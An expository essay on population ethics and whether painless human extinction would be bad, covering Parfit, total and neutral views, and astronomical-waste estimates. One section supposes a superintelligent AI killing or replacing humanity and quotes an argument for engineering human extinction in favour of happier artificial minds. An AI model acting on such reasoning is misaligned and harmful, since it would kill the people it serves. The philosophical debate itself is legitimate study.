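# Population ethics and whether painless human extinction would be bad

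## What is at issue when extinction is painless

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Most of ethics is about how to treat a given set of people, but population ethics requires comparing worlds that differ in how many people they contain or in who those people are. Human extinction is an extreme case because the comparison is between a world with future generations and a world with none.

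Whether human extinction would be bad, and how bad, is hardest to judge when nobody suffers. Painless extinction means the end of humanity without suffering, either because everyone dies instantly or because people stop having children. How bad this would be bears on how much effort should go into lowering existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing the chance of a good future. In *Extinction risk and population ethics*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) lists asteroids, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence among the possible causes of an early extinction.

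Much of the modern debate goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, and later surveys broadly support that prediction. Parfit thought this answer was mistaken and that the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent is "very much greater".

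Parfit's claim makes sense only if something besides the death toll changes when the last people die. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone adds only 80 million deaths. But it also leaves nobody to have descendants, on a planet that Parfit expected to stay habitable for at least another billion years.

He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would object to the loss of all the happiness future people would have had. Others see little value in the mere sum and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community, where the highest achievements probably lie ahead. The two groups agree for different reasons, and only the utilitarians need the premise that adding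 happy people makes the world better.

### Suffering, lost years and unlived lives

Parfit's example of a nuclear war combines several kinds of damage. People suffer burns, radiation sickness and grief. People now alive lose the years they would otherwise have had, and people who would have been born later never exist. Painless extinction involves no suffering by definition, so if it is bad, it must be bad for some other reason.

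Greaves lists only two possible sources of extinction's badness, the pain and suffering of the process and the absence of later lives. This list is incomplete for painless cases, because a person can lose forty years of life without feeling anything. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a reason to doubt that deaths alone could explain why extinction would be bad. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them.

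Why should a painless death harm anyone? The most widely accepted answer, as Mogensen reports it, is that death harms a person to the extent that her life would have been better had she not died when she did. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. The harm lies in the gap between the life she had and the longer life she would have had, and she need not experience that gap. If a woman of thirty who would have lived happily to eighty dies in her sleep, she loses fifty good years. (By the same reasoning death can be a benefit, if the remaining years would have been wretched.)

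The account relies on a counterfactual notion of harm. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, distinguishes a temporal sense of harm, in which an act leaves people worse off than they were before, from a counterfactual sense, in which it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who dies instantly no longer exists to be worse off than before. The counterfactual sense can still count the death as a harm, because it compares the person's whole life with the life they would otherwise have had.

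Judging how much would be lost in extinction does require a clear alternative, though. Mogensen discusses a case of McMahan's in which a young person absentmindedly steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. If her death is compared with surviving the same crash with terrible injuries and dying of them a few weeks later, she seems to have lost almost nothing. By the same reasoning, no extinction would ever be a great loss, since whatever ended humanity would, in the nearest alternative, have ended it slightly later. Hardly anyone thinks the bus victim lost so little. People compare her death with the life she would have had if no bus had hit her, and the natural comparison for humanity is a history without the catastrophe.

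None of this carries over straightforwardly to people who never exist. McMahan assumes, though he admits the point is controversial, that existence cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for the person who never exists, but there is no such person. He does think coming into existence can be *good* for someone whose life is worth living, which is a weaker claim because it involves no comparison. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, disagrees with him and accepts that existence can be better for a person than never existing. But even on her view, a loss to someone who never exists differs from a loss to someone who does, and whether it matters morally needs a separate argument.

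Extinction by instant death and extinction by universal childlessness raise different questions. Instant death would take years of life from 8 billion living people, so someone who gives no weight to unborn generations can still call it the worst catastrophe in history. That objection does not apply if people stop having children and everyone now alive lives out a full life. Only followers of Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to the person who dies, will find no victim in either case.

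### The infertility pill

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover gives the clearest version of the childless ending. As Roberts describes it, everyone now alive takes a pill that gives them the best life available to them but also makes them infertile. They live well and die in due course, and humanity goes extinct.

In Roberts's example, if many people refuse the pill, those now alive have a welfare level of 8 and a great many later people have 10. If everyone takes it, those now alive have 10, and Roberts gives the later people an asterisk instead of a number. They don't exist in that outcome, so they have no welfare level in it. If she wrote zero, she would be assuming that never existing is like having a life of no value.

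Other philosophers have described similar cases. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that would leave them unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children and prefers that humanity end this way, with insentient robots to care for the last old people.

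All of these cases are hard to imagine. Roberts points out that people who can't have a baby, or enjoy anyone else's, lose something large, and that welfare is hardly something one gets from a pill. She also wonders whether people would really be untroubled by being the last generation. These doubts matter because someone who finds the pill outcome terrible may be picturing silent schools and a lonely old age, which the description rules out. The reaction is evidence about the value of future people only if it persists once the person stops picturing these things.

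According to Roberts, McMahan thinks that it does persist. He reasons that since the pill makes things better for every existing person and yet makes the outcome worse, the explanation for why it is worse must refer to the people who could have had good lives and now won't exist. But Parfit's friends of art and science could agree that the outcome is worse and explain this by the discoveries nobody will make, rather than the welfare of the people who would have made them. The pill example supports only the weaker conclusion that anyone who thinks the outcome is bad has to find a reason other than harm to people who exist.

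### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

Comparing such outcomes requires a measure of how people fare. Lifetime welfare measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life with zero welfare is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calls this a "neutral life". Because lifetime welfare covers the whole life, an early death already counts as lower welfare for the person who dies and need not be counted separately.

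A population axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in how many people, or which people, ever live. Greaves contrasts this with the easier task of ranking outcomes that contain exactly the same people. Two philosophers can agree on every ranking in the easier task and still disagree when the number of people varies. Suppose one ranks outcomes by total welfare and the other by average welfare. If the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the higher total also has the higher average, so their rankings match. Their rankings can differ only when the number of people differs, as it does between extinction and survival, because after extinction no future people would exist.

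An axiology ranks outcomes but does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, the outcome might be dreadful although nobody had acted wrongly. Parfit therefore asks both whether it would be bad that history ended with his thousand-year people and whether they would have acted wrongly. He states a principle for each question. On the Narrow Telic Principle, an outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. On the Narrow Deontic Principle, an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. The first implies that it would not be bad for history to end with the thousand-year people, and the second implies that they would not have acted wrongly. Parfit considered both principles deeply mistaken, but he granted that they are not *obviously* mistaken, because it is natural to doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

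A person can accept one principle and reject the other. The philosopher David Boonin, as Parfit reads him, accepts that an outcome can be much worse without being worse for anybody, but denies that bringing it about is wrong if it is worse for nobody. Boonin compares this to ordinary judgements about charity. Most people think it would be better if a rich person gave a fairly small sum that would save a distant child's life, but also that keeping the money is not wrong. Similarly, someone could regard the end of humanity through childlessness as an enormous loss and still deny that any couple has a duty to have a baby.

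### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition that follows, and uses the distinction to sort views about what makes extinction bad. It resembles the distinction between dying and being dead, in that a person can dread either without the other.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short in going extinct, so if there are none of these, nothing bad has happened. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, knowledge or art that will never exist. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than carrying on. Most pro-extinctionists nonetheless oppose killing anyone. David Benatar, the best known of them today, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only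 the latter, in which people stop having children.

Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe whose death toll rises over a week and which gets worse as more people die. When the last person dies, the badness levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and falls on a pro-extinctionist view. Parfit's claim about the final 1 percent means that the jump is gigantic, but a further-loss theorist could also think it fairly small.

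Torres applies the scheme to two cases involving a superintelligent AI. In one it kills everyone instantly, and in the other it persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children. An equivalence theorist who accepts the deprivation account will condemn the killing but not object to the persuasion. A further-loss theorist will consider both disasters, even if the killing is worse.

The classification tells us what a view concludes about extinction, but much less about why. Both of Parfit's groups hold further-loss views, although only one of them counts happiness. Numbers help us work out what particular theories about welfare imply.

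### Three outcomes

Take the following invented outcomes, with lifetime welfare for each person:

| Outcome | 8 billion existing people | 1 trillion later people |
|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 50 | 60 |
| LAST GENERATION | 51 | never exist |
| SUDDEN DEATH | 30 | never exist |

In SURVIVAL, humanity continues for a long time and later people live somewhat better than people do now. There are 125 later people for every person alive today, a cautious figure by the standards of this literature. LAST GENERATION is Glover's pill case, in which everyone now alive does slightly better than they otherwise would have and nobody comes after them. In SUDDEN DEATH, everyone dies at once, without pain or warning. The drop from 50 to 30 is each person's loss on the deprivation account, which is the value of the years they would have gone on to live. Real people would lose very different amounts, a child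 far more than a man of ninety, but equal figures keep the arithmetic simple.

The example is deliberately simplified. It treats each outcome as certain, ignores animals, and counts only welfare, so it leaves out the loss of art and science. It also makes the substantial assumption that no successors take humanity's place. Mogensen imagines a future with no biological humans but with billions of minds running on computers, originally copied from human brains and still psychologically much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction.

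LAST GENERATION and SUDDEN DEATH contain exactly the same people, so comparing them requires no population axiology. Each person has 21 more units of welfare in LAST GENERATION. Comparing either outcome with SURVIVAL does require a population axiology, because SURVIVAL adds a trillion lives. It also gives each existing person 20 more units than SUDDEN DEATH. But each existing person has one unit less in SURVIVAL than in LAST GENERATION, so in that comparison existing people's interests favour extinction, and the only welfare that favours survival belongs to people who will never exist unless humanity survives.

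## The total view: most of the loss is the people who never live

On the total view, the outcome with the larger sum of lifetime welfare is better. If n people ever live in an outcome, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their levels of lifetime welfare, the value of the outcome is

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = n × Q

where Q is the average. The total can rise because people's lives go better or because more people have good lives, and as *Population Ethics* explains, the view makes no distinction between the two. People who never exist have no term in the sum. For the three outcomes above, the sums are:

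| Outcome | Existing people | Later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 0.4 trillion | 60 trillion | 60.4 trillion |
| LAST GENERATION | 0.408 trillion | none | 0.408 trillion |
| SUDDEN DEATH | 0.24 trillion | none | 0.24 trillion |

Later people account for about 99 percent of the value of SURVIVAL. SUDDEN DEATH is worse than SURVIVAL by 60.16 trillion units, and only 0.16 trillion of that, about 0.3 percent, is the loss to the 8 billion people who die. LAST GENERATION is worse than SURVIVAL by 59.99 trillion, although everyone in it is slightly better off. A total utilitarian should therefore think universal childlessness is almost as bad as the instant death of everyone. In the nineteenth century, Sidgwick did not object to celibacy in individuals, but he wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

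Whether the extinction is painless also makes little difference to the total loss. If everyone in SUDDEN DEATH died in such agony that their lifetime welfare fell from 30 to −20, the suffering would be horrifying, and it would wipe out as much welfare as all existing people have in SURVIVAL. But the total loss would rise only from 60.16 trillion to 60.56 trillion, an increase of less than 1 percent.

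The same sums support Parfit's judgement about the two nuclear wars. If 1 percent of people survive, rebuild, and still have a trillion successors, the loss from the war that kills 99 percent is about 0.16 trillion units. Killing the last 1 percent adds a loss of 0.0016 trillion from shortened lives and 60 trillion from lives that never start, which together is almost 400 times the loss from the first war.

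All these proportions are based on 125 later people for each person now alive. Most writers who hold the total view think the real ratio is far higher.

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that every year in which nobody has settled the surrounding galaxies wastes energy that could have supported good lives, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He tries to estimate how many lives that energy could have supported.

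The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom uses estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, then every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

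Someone who doubts that a computer could host a conscious mind can use his second estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star. That gives 10²³ people in the supercluster and a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second. This total is smaller than his first, 10³⁸, by a factor of 10¹⁵, but it is enough for his argument. He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption about a civilisation able to settle galaxies.

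If settling space one second sooner creates ten trillion lives, few charities could do as much good as faster technology. Bostrom thinks preventing extinction matters even more, because extinction would destroy the whole future, whereas a delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades.

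He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His figure follows if we assume that a settled civilisation could use the stars for a billion years and would keep a constant size. Starting 10 million years late would then lose 1 percent of its lives, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. If the stars remain usable for longer, the same cut in risk is worth a longer delay. On the billion-year assumption, a ten-year delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk by one millionth of a percentage point.

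This is why Bostrom says that, for standard utilitarians, "maximize expected utility" can be simplified to "minimize existential risk". He reaches a different answer for people who give weight only to existing persons. The argument also works for someone who values things other than pleasure, such as friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that a significant part of what they value keeps adding up as more people have it and doesn't shrink too fast with distance in time. It assumes that a civilisation that escapes the present danger will probably last for an enormously long time, which some philosophers dispute.

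### Estimates of how many people there could be

Later authors have tried to estimate how many lives the future holds. Some of their figures are for what is physically possible, and others are expected values, calculated by multiplying each possible population by its probability and adding the results. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives figures of the first kind, which Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reports as at least 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital persons are possible. These figures are based on a cautious assumption of one billion lives per century in each star system, but they are not forecasts. Mogensen notes that the philosopher Toby Ord also describes his subject as "potential, not prophecy".

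In the most modest of the later estimates, Newberry assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth. He takes a million years as humanity's natural lifespan, a figure he gets from Ord and checks against the lifespans of other mammal species. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and he assumes 11 billion lives in each century after that. This makes roughly 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, future lives, about a thousand times the number of people who have lived so far. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a related paper reaches the same number by assuming a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives per century.

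*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they also run their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion lives per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
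| Greaves and MacAskill, low | a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System | 10¹⁸ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main | some chance of wider settlement or digital minds | 10²⁴ |
| Newberry, Solar System settled | 20 quintillion lives per century for 2.5 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| *Superintelligence*, biological | known physical limits | 10³⁵ |
| *Superintelligence*, digital | the same limits, with emulated human minds | 10⁵⁸ |

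The expected values are so high because small probabilities of huge futures dominate them. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 percent chance of there being no future people only halves an expected number. A 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, set against a baseline of ten billion per century for a million years, multiplies it by 100. Pessimism about the coming decades therefore makes surprisingly little difference, as long as the danger eventually passes. (It makes a great deal of difference if it doesn't. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 17 percent, and if that risk recurred every century for ever, humanity would last about six centuries on average.)

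These models deserve some caution even apart from their assumptions. Newberry imagines a very sceptical reader who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and anything beyond it no chance, and who expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. He reports that such a reader should still expect 10²⁸ future lives, but the inputs he lists multiply to something closer to 10²³. On the total view, future lives hold nearly all the value under either estimate, but a 100,000-fold error could matter to someone comparing a particular project with its alternatives.

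On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. They estimate that $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on preventing extinction-level pandemics adds 200 million future lives on their main estimate, 200 on the low one and 0.02 on the smallest. Bednets therefore do slightly more good on the smallest estimate. The total view makes extinction by far the greatest loss on any of these figures, but that doesn't mean preventing it is always the best use of the next $100.

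### Why add happy people to the sum?

People who hold the total view usually start with the thought that a happy life is good and that more of a good thing is better. On this view, if a child will grow up to enjoy her life, her existence makes the world better in itself, apart from any joy she brings her parents. How much better depends on how much better her life is than a neutral one.

Almost everybody gives some weight to how many people exist. *Population Ethics* compares today's world of about 8 billion people with a world containing a single person who is slightly happier than today's average. Hardly anyone would prefer the second. On the total view, the second world is worse because billions of good lives are missing from it, and a world in which humanity has died out is worse for the same reason.

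Holders of the view add that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens, a claim Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley make in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. A toothache in the year 3000 will hurt as much as one today. If the happiness of someone born then also counts as much as that of someone born now, and there may be trillions of such people, it is hard to see how their absence could be a minor matter.

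The total view does not imply that people should have as many children as possible. An extra person on a crowded planet may reduce other people's welfare by more than her own life adds, which lowers the total. But the view does count the welfare of existing people and of additional people on a single scale, so a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in the other, which critics think is a serious mistake.

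### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit, whose argument about the last 1 percent has much in common with the total view, also raised the most famous objection to it. Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and 26 colleagues (2021) quote his original formulation in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*: for any population of at least ten billion people who all live extremely well, one can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members "have lives that are barely worth living".

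On the scale used here, ten billion people at 90 have a total of 900 billion. Ten trillion people at 0.1 have a total of one trillion, so their world is better on the total view. Nebel, in *Totalism without Repugnance*, makes the example harder to accept by replacing the ten trillion people with oysters, or with infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. The total view seems to imply that a large enough number of either would be better than ten billion flourishing humans.

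The objection applies directly to extinction. In LAST GENERATION, 8 billion people live well at 51 and have no successors. Suppose instead that those same people had lives at 1, barely worth living, and were followed by 500 billion people also at 1. The total view favours this second world, because its total is 508 billion rather than 408 billion. Yet existing people would give up nearly everything good in their lives, and nobody who came after them would live well either. Many people who would like humanity to survive would balk at survival on those terms.

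One reply is to doubt the intuition. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, and even worse at imagining the sum of many small values. They may also picture themselves in each population and ask which one they would rather join. And "barely worth living" is easy to misunderstand. Parfit's example was a life of only muzak and potatoes, which some philosophers argue isn't worth living at all. Anyone who pictures a drab, slightly miserable life and objects to trillions of such lives is judging a case that is also bad on the total view.

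Another is to show that the conclusion follows from premises that don't rely on adding up welfare. This is Parfit's mere addition paradox, which *Population Ethics* sets out in three steps. World A contains ten billion people at 90. World A+ contains the same people at 90 plus another ten billion at 70, whose existence harms nobody. It's hard to see how adding them could make the world worse. World B contains twenty billion people, all at 85. B has a higher total than A+, a higher average (85 against 80) and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. If A+ is no worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A. Repeating these steps enough times leads to an immense population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

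Every way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion means giving up another plausible principle. One can say that adding people with good lives makes a world worse, that equality at a higher average is no improvement, or that "better than" isn't transitive. Several impossibility theorems prove more generally that no population axiology can satisfy every principle philosophers would like it to. Defenders of the total view point out that it satisfies all the principles in these theorems except the one that forbids the repugnant conclusion. They would rather accept this strange conclusion about an imaginary world than give up one of the other principles. Zuber and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the conclusion is true, but agree that avoiding it shouldn't be a requirement for every theory.

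This is a decent defence, though its strength depends on how the total view compares with its rivals. The theorems show that every theory has some unwelcome implication, but not that the total view is the least bad.

### Higher and lower goods

Another response still adds up welfare across lives but represents each life's welfare differently. Mogensen describes a version of the total view, lexical total utilitarianism, on which a life's welfare is a pair of numbers (a, b) instead of a single number. The first measures something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures", and the second measures the lower ones. To rank two populations, we total the first and second numbers separately, then compare the first totals. The second totals matter only if the first are equal, just as words are alphabetized by their second letters only when their first letters match.

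A population of lives at (100, 0) is then better than any number of lives at (0, 1), because zeros in the first column never add up to 100. The view still ranks populations by their sum, but it no longer implies that enough oysters would be better than a population of flourishing humans. It also means that a human history cut short by extinction but full of higher goods could be better than an endless one containing only mild comfort.

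Giving one kind of good such strict priority creates a problem with risk, and *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* attacks these theories on that ground. If no quantity of lower pleasure can ever match a higher one, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single extra higher pleasure should take precedence over certain comfort for billions of people. In Nebel's less rigid version, as Mogensen describes it, a difference in higher goods outranks everything else only when it exceeds a threshold, while smaller differences can be traded against lower goods at a finite rate. This eases the problem somewhat, but it requires defending a threshold, and it's not obvious where to set one.

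### The animals in the sum

The formula isn't restricted to humans, and including animals could change the answer about extinction. Mogensen points out that humans displace wild animals, with populations of land vertebrates falling by an average of 28 percent over about forty years, and that humans breed vast numbers of farm animals, often in conditions that may make the animals' lives worse than nothing.

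If wild animals have lives barely worth living, human survival may replace a very large population at a low level of welfare with a smaller one at a high level. The total view might then favour human extinction for the sake of the larger population. This is the repugnant conclusion applied to a population that would actually exist. If most wild animals have lives *not* worth living, their decline counts in favour of human survival. The calculation also depends on the very long run, since the brightening Sun will destroy the biosphere in roughly a billion years unless someone with advanced technology protects it. Nobody has done this calculation properly, and it could favour either survival or extinction.

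Farm animals are easier to quantify. The United States produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, about thirty for each resident. At that rate, a person who lives for eighty years accounts for 2,400 chickens. If each later person in SURVIVAL has a lifetime welfare of 60, an average lifetime welfare of −0.025 per chicken would cancel it. It is disputed whether broilers have negative welfare at all. Mogensen cites a description of their sheds as "Dante-esque" and a careful study which concludes that the birds lead short, unexciting lives without large-scale suffering.

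If a single number measures the welfare in each life, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any amount of human happiness. Lexical total utilitarianism removes that possibility, provided that the chickens' suffering belongs only in the second column. A life rich in higher goods would then justify any number of lives that are only just worse than nothing. Some readers will find this a relief, and others will think it far too convenient for humans, who farm the chickens.

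### If artificial minds take humanity's place

The formula isn't restricted to *Homo sapiens*, so human extinction need not eliminate the future's value. Suppose that a superintelligent AI kills everyone, as in SUDDEN DEATH, and that a trillion artificial minds then live at 60. The total is 60.24 trillion, only 0.16 trillion less than in SURVIVAL, and that shortfall is the loss to the people the AI killed. If the artificial minds live at 61, the total is 61.24 trillion, and this history ranks above SURVIVAL even though the AI killed 8 billion people.

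Someone can accept this ranking and still reject the killing, by holding that people have rights which nobody may violate for the sake of a better outcome. But a utilitarian who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome can't appeal to such rights, and can object only by doubting that the new minds would be conscious or have good lives. Derek Shiller, a philosopher quoted in Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, accepts the implication and argues that if artificial minds would live significantly better lives than humans, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them.

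Few others go so far, but several prominent writers on existential risk define their terms so that a successor could count as humanity. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord would include any new kind of moral agent that humans bring about. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. These definitions affect how they classify an AI takeover. An engineered plague that killed everyone would leave the future empty, whereas a superintelligence that seized control might fill other star systems with artificial workers. If those workers were conscious, their lives would count. The result could range from wonderful to far worse than extinction, depending largely on the superintelligence's goals.

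Torres objects that such definitions hide a serious disagreement. Two people may both say that human extinction must not happen, even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other hopes to see it replaced. On the broad definition, a superintelligence with the right moral status that killed every member of our species would have committed something closer to genocide than to omnicide, the murder of everyone. Torres therefore considers a superintelligence that lacks this status and leaves no worthy successors. In that case, a total utilitarian who accepts a figure like 10⁵⁸ would think that killing 8 billion people was a tiny part of what went wrong. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, would count only the harm to those 8 billion.

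Finneron-Burns rejects the broad definition. She imagines that humans upload their minds to computers, or an AI becomes conscious, and the machines make discoveries, enjoy culture and flourish. On her account humanity has still ended, because humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She thinks intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans going extinct with nothing after them.

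Finneron-Burns sees that this requires an explanation of why bodies matter, and offers one from Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the cosmos from what matters to us. Our kinship with other humans matters to us even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos. This seems to explain well why people would grieve at being replaced. It is a weaker argument against the total view, because a total utilitarian can agree that people care about their own kind and still rank outcomes without taking any group's side. Finneron-Burns needs a reason to think that an impartial ranking leaves something out, and an appeal to what matters to *us* doesn't obviously supply it.

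Mogensen describes a position on which humanity should perhaps preserve the quality of the values that govern the future, whatever bodies its descendants have. Present human values are no doubt mistaken in many ways, but building on them may offer a better chance of a good future than leaving it to nature or to whatever a successor species happens to want. On this view, it wouldn't matter if people's descendants became unrecognisable, so long as they changed for reasons that people today could in some sense endorse. Minds that grew out of human civilisation through argument and choice might then be acceptable successors, while a machine that seized power probably wouldn't be, even if both led equally happy lives.

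A total utilitarian can share the worry about a successor's values, since minds that don't care about welfare are unlikely to fill the universe with happy lives. But on the total view, those values matter only through their effects. If a machine with completely alien aims would create more happiness as a by-product than humanity's descendants would, the total view implies that the machine would be the better successor.

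## The neutral view: people who never exist lose nothing that counts

On the total view, about 99 percent of the value of SURVIVAL belongs to people who would never exist if humanity died out. Many people would not count this value. They want people's lives to go well, and a child who is never conceived has no life that could go well or badly.

Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) defended this attitude in response to a stock objection to utilitarianism, that utilitarians must have as many children as possible so long as the children would be happy on balance. Narveson thought this might follow if the aim is the largest total of happiness, but much less clearly if it is Bentham and Mill's "greatest happiness of the greatest number". He argued that any calculation of utility presupposes people whose happiness is in question. He concluded that a new person's future happiness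 is no reason to create her, although her future misery would be a reason not to. He later summarized the idea in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

The attitude is common in practical life. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) gives the example of road safety. Safer roads save people who then have children and grandchildren, and these descendants eventually far outnumber the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety count only the people saved. Broome explains this by saying that most people regard the welfare of an added person as ethically neutral. Overcrowding can't be the explanation, because the people saved use up resources too, and nobody counts that as a reason against saving them. Broome finds the neutral view very attractive but argues that it must be rejected.

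### Whose welfare counts?

The neutral view holds that adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, leaving aside her effects on other people. Other philosophers begin by asking whose welfare matters, and they have given at least three answers.

On the existing-people-only view, only the interests of people now alive count. (Bostrom calls this view "person-affecting", but most philosophers use that label for a much larger family of views.) The view is simple to apply, but it gives no weight to anyone who will live in 2250. If a company buries toxic waste that will start to leak then, the suffering it causes does not count on this view.

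Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever we choose. This includes a baby due next month, but probably not the victims of the waste. Almost any large decision affects who has children with whom and when, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would also have existed if we had chosen differently. This effect is the source of the non-identity problem.

Actualists count everyone who ever exists, including the people of 2250. But who exists can depend on the choice being made. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live in constant agony. If they conceive a child, its suffering counts. If they don't, there is no child, and an actualist can't point to anyone as the reason for not conceiving. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher David Heyd, but finds it "impossible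 to believe" that there is no reason against creating such a life.

Roberts has another case against actualism. A man has a welfare level of 10, and a certain second person never exists. If that person had existed as his slave, the man would have had 12 and the slave 1. They could also both have existed at 5. An actualist looks only at the man and finds that he would have been better off with a slave. But to explain why the actual world is at least as good as the one with the slave, one has to mention how badly the slave would have fared, even though the slave never exists.

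### The three outcomes without the later people

If only people now alive count, SUDDEN DEATH is the worst of the three outcomes because it takes 160 billion units from the living. That is the entire loss on this view, compared with 0.3 percent of the loss on the total view.

On the neutral view, LAST GENERATION is the best of the three outcomes, because everyone alive gets one extra unit and nothing counts against it. Necessitarians agree, since only the people now alive exist in all three outcomes.

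An actualist's ranking of the two outcomes depends on which one happens. If humanity survives, the later people are actual, and if existence can be better for them than never existing, SURVIVAL is better by almost 60 trillion units. If everyone takes the infertility pill, the later people are not actual, and LAST GENERATION is better by 8 billion. Whichever option people choose turns out to be the better one, so the ranking can't help them decide.

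Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that if only effects on persons count, extinction is bad only if existing people lose more from it than they gain. He imagines people dying early in exchange for a short period of extreme well-being that makes up for the missing years. If everyone in SUDDEN DEATH had enjoyed a last decade so wonderful that their lifetime welfare came to 51, their deaths would count no more heavily against the outcome than childlessness does in LAST GENERATION. Da Silva doesn't think this settles the question, because he thinks lost welfare can be bad without being bad for anyone. But he also thinks large enough gains to the living can outweigh it.

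### McMahan's explanation and Roberts's missing premise

McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst event that could realistically happen. In *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, McMahan (2025) grants that this is partly because it would frustrate the interests of the people alive at the time, and perhaps those of past people too. But he argues that if extinction is as bad as he believes, the main reason must be the vast number of very good lives that nobody would live. This suggests that there is a moral reason to create people just because their lives would be worth living, contrary to common-sense morality.

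Roberts finds three premises in his explanation, and accepts all of them:

- Merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and not only because their welfare would raise a total.
- They matter whether or not they ever actually exist.
- Coming into existence with a happy life is a benefit to the person who has it.

She denies it follows that extinction is bad, because a person can matter even if some of her losses don't. To reach his conclusion, McMahan needs a fourth premise, that a person's loss counts against an outcome in the same way whether or not she ever exists in it.

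Roberts proposes a rival principle, the loss distinction thesis. A person's loss in one outcome, compared with another, counts morally only if she exists at some time in the outcome where she suffers the loss. If a driver hits a child, the child exists in the world where she is injured, so her loss counts against that world. If her parents had never conceived her, she would have missed a whole happy life, but that loss would not count because she would never have existed. Under this thesis, the one unit that each of 8 billion people loses in SURVIVAL counts, but the 60 units that each of a trillion people loses in LAST GENERATION do not, because those people never exist in that outcome.

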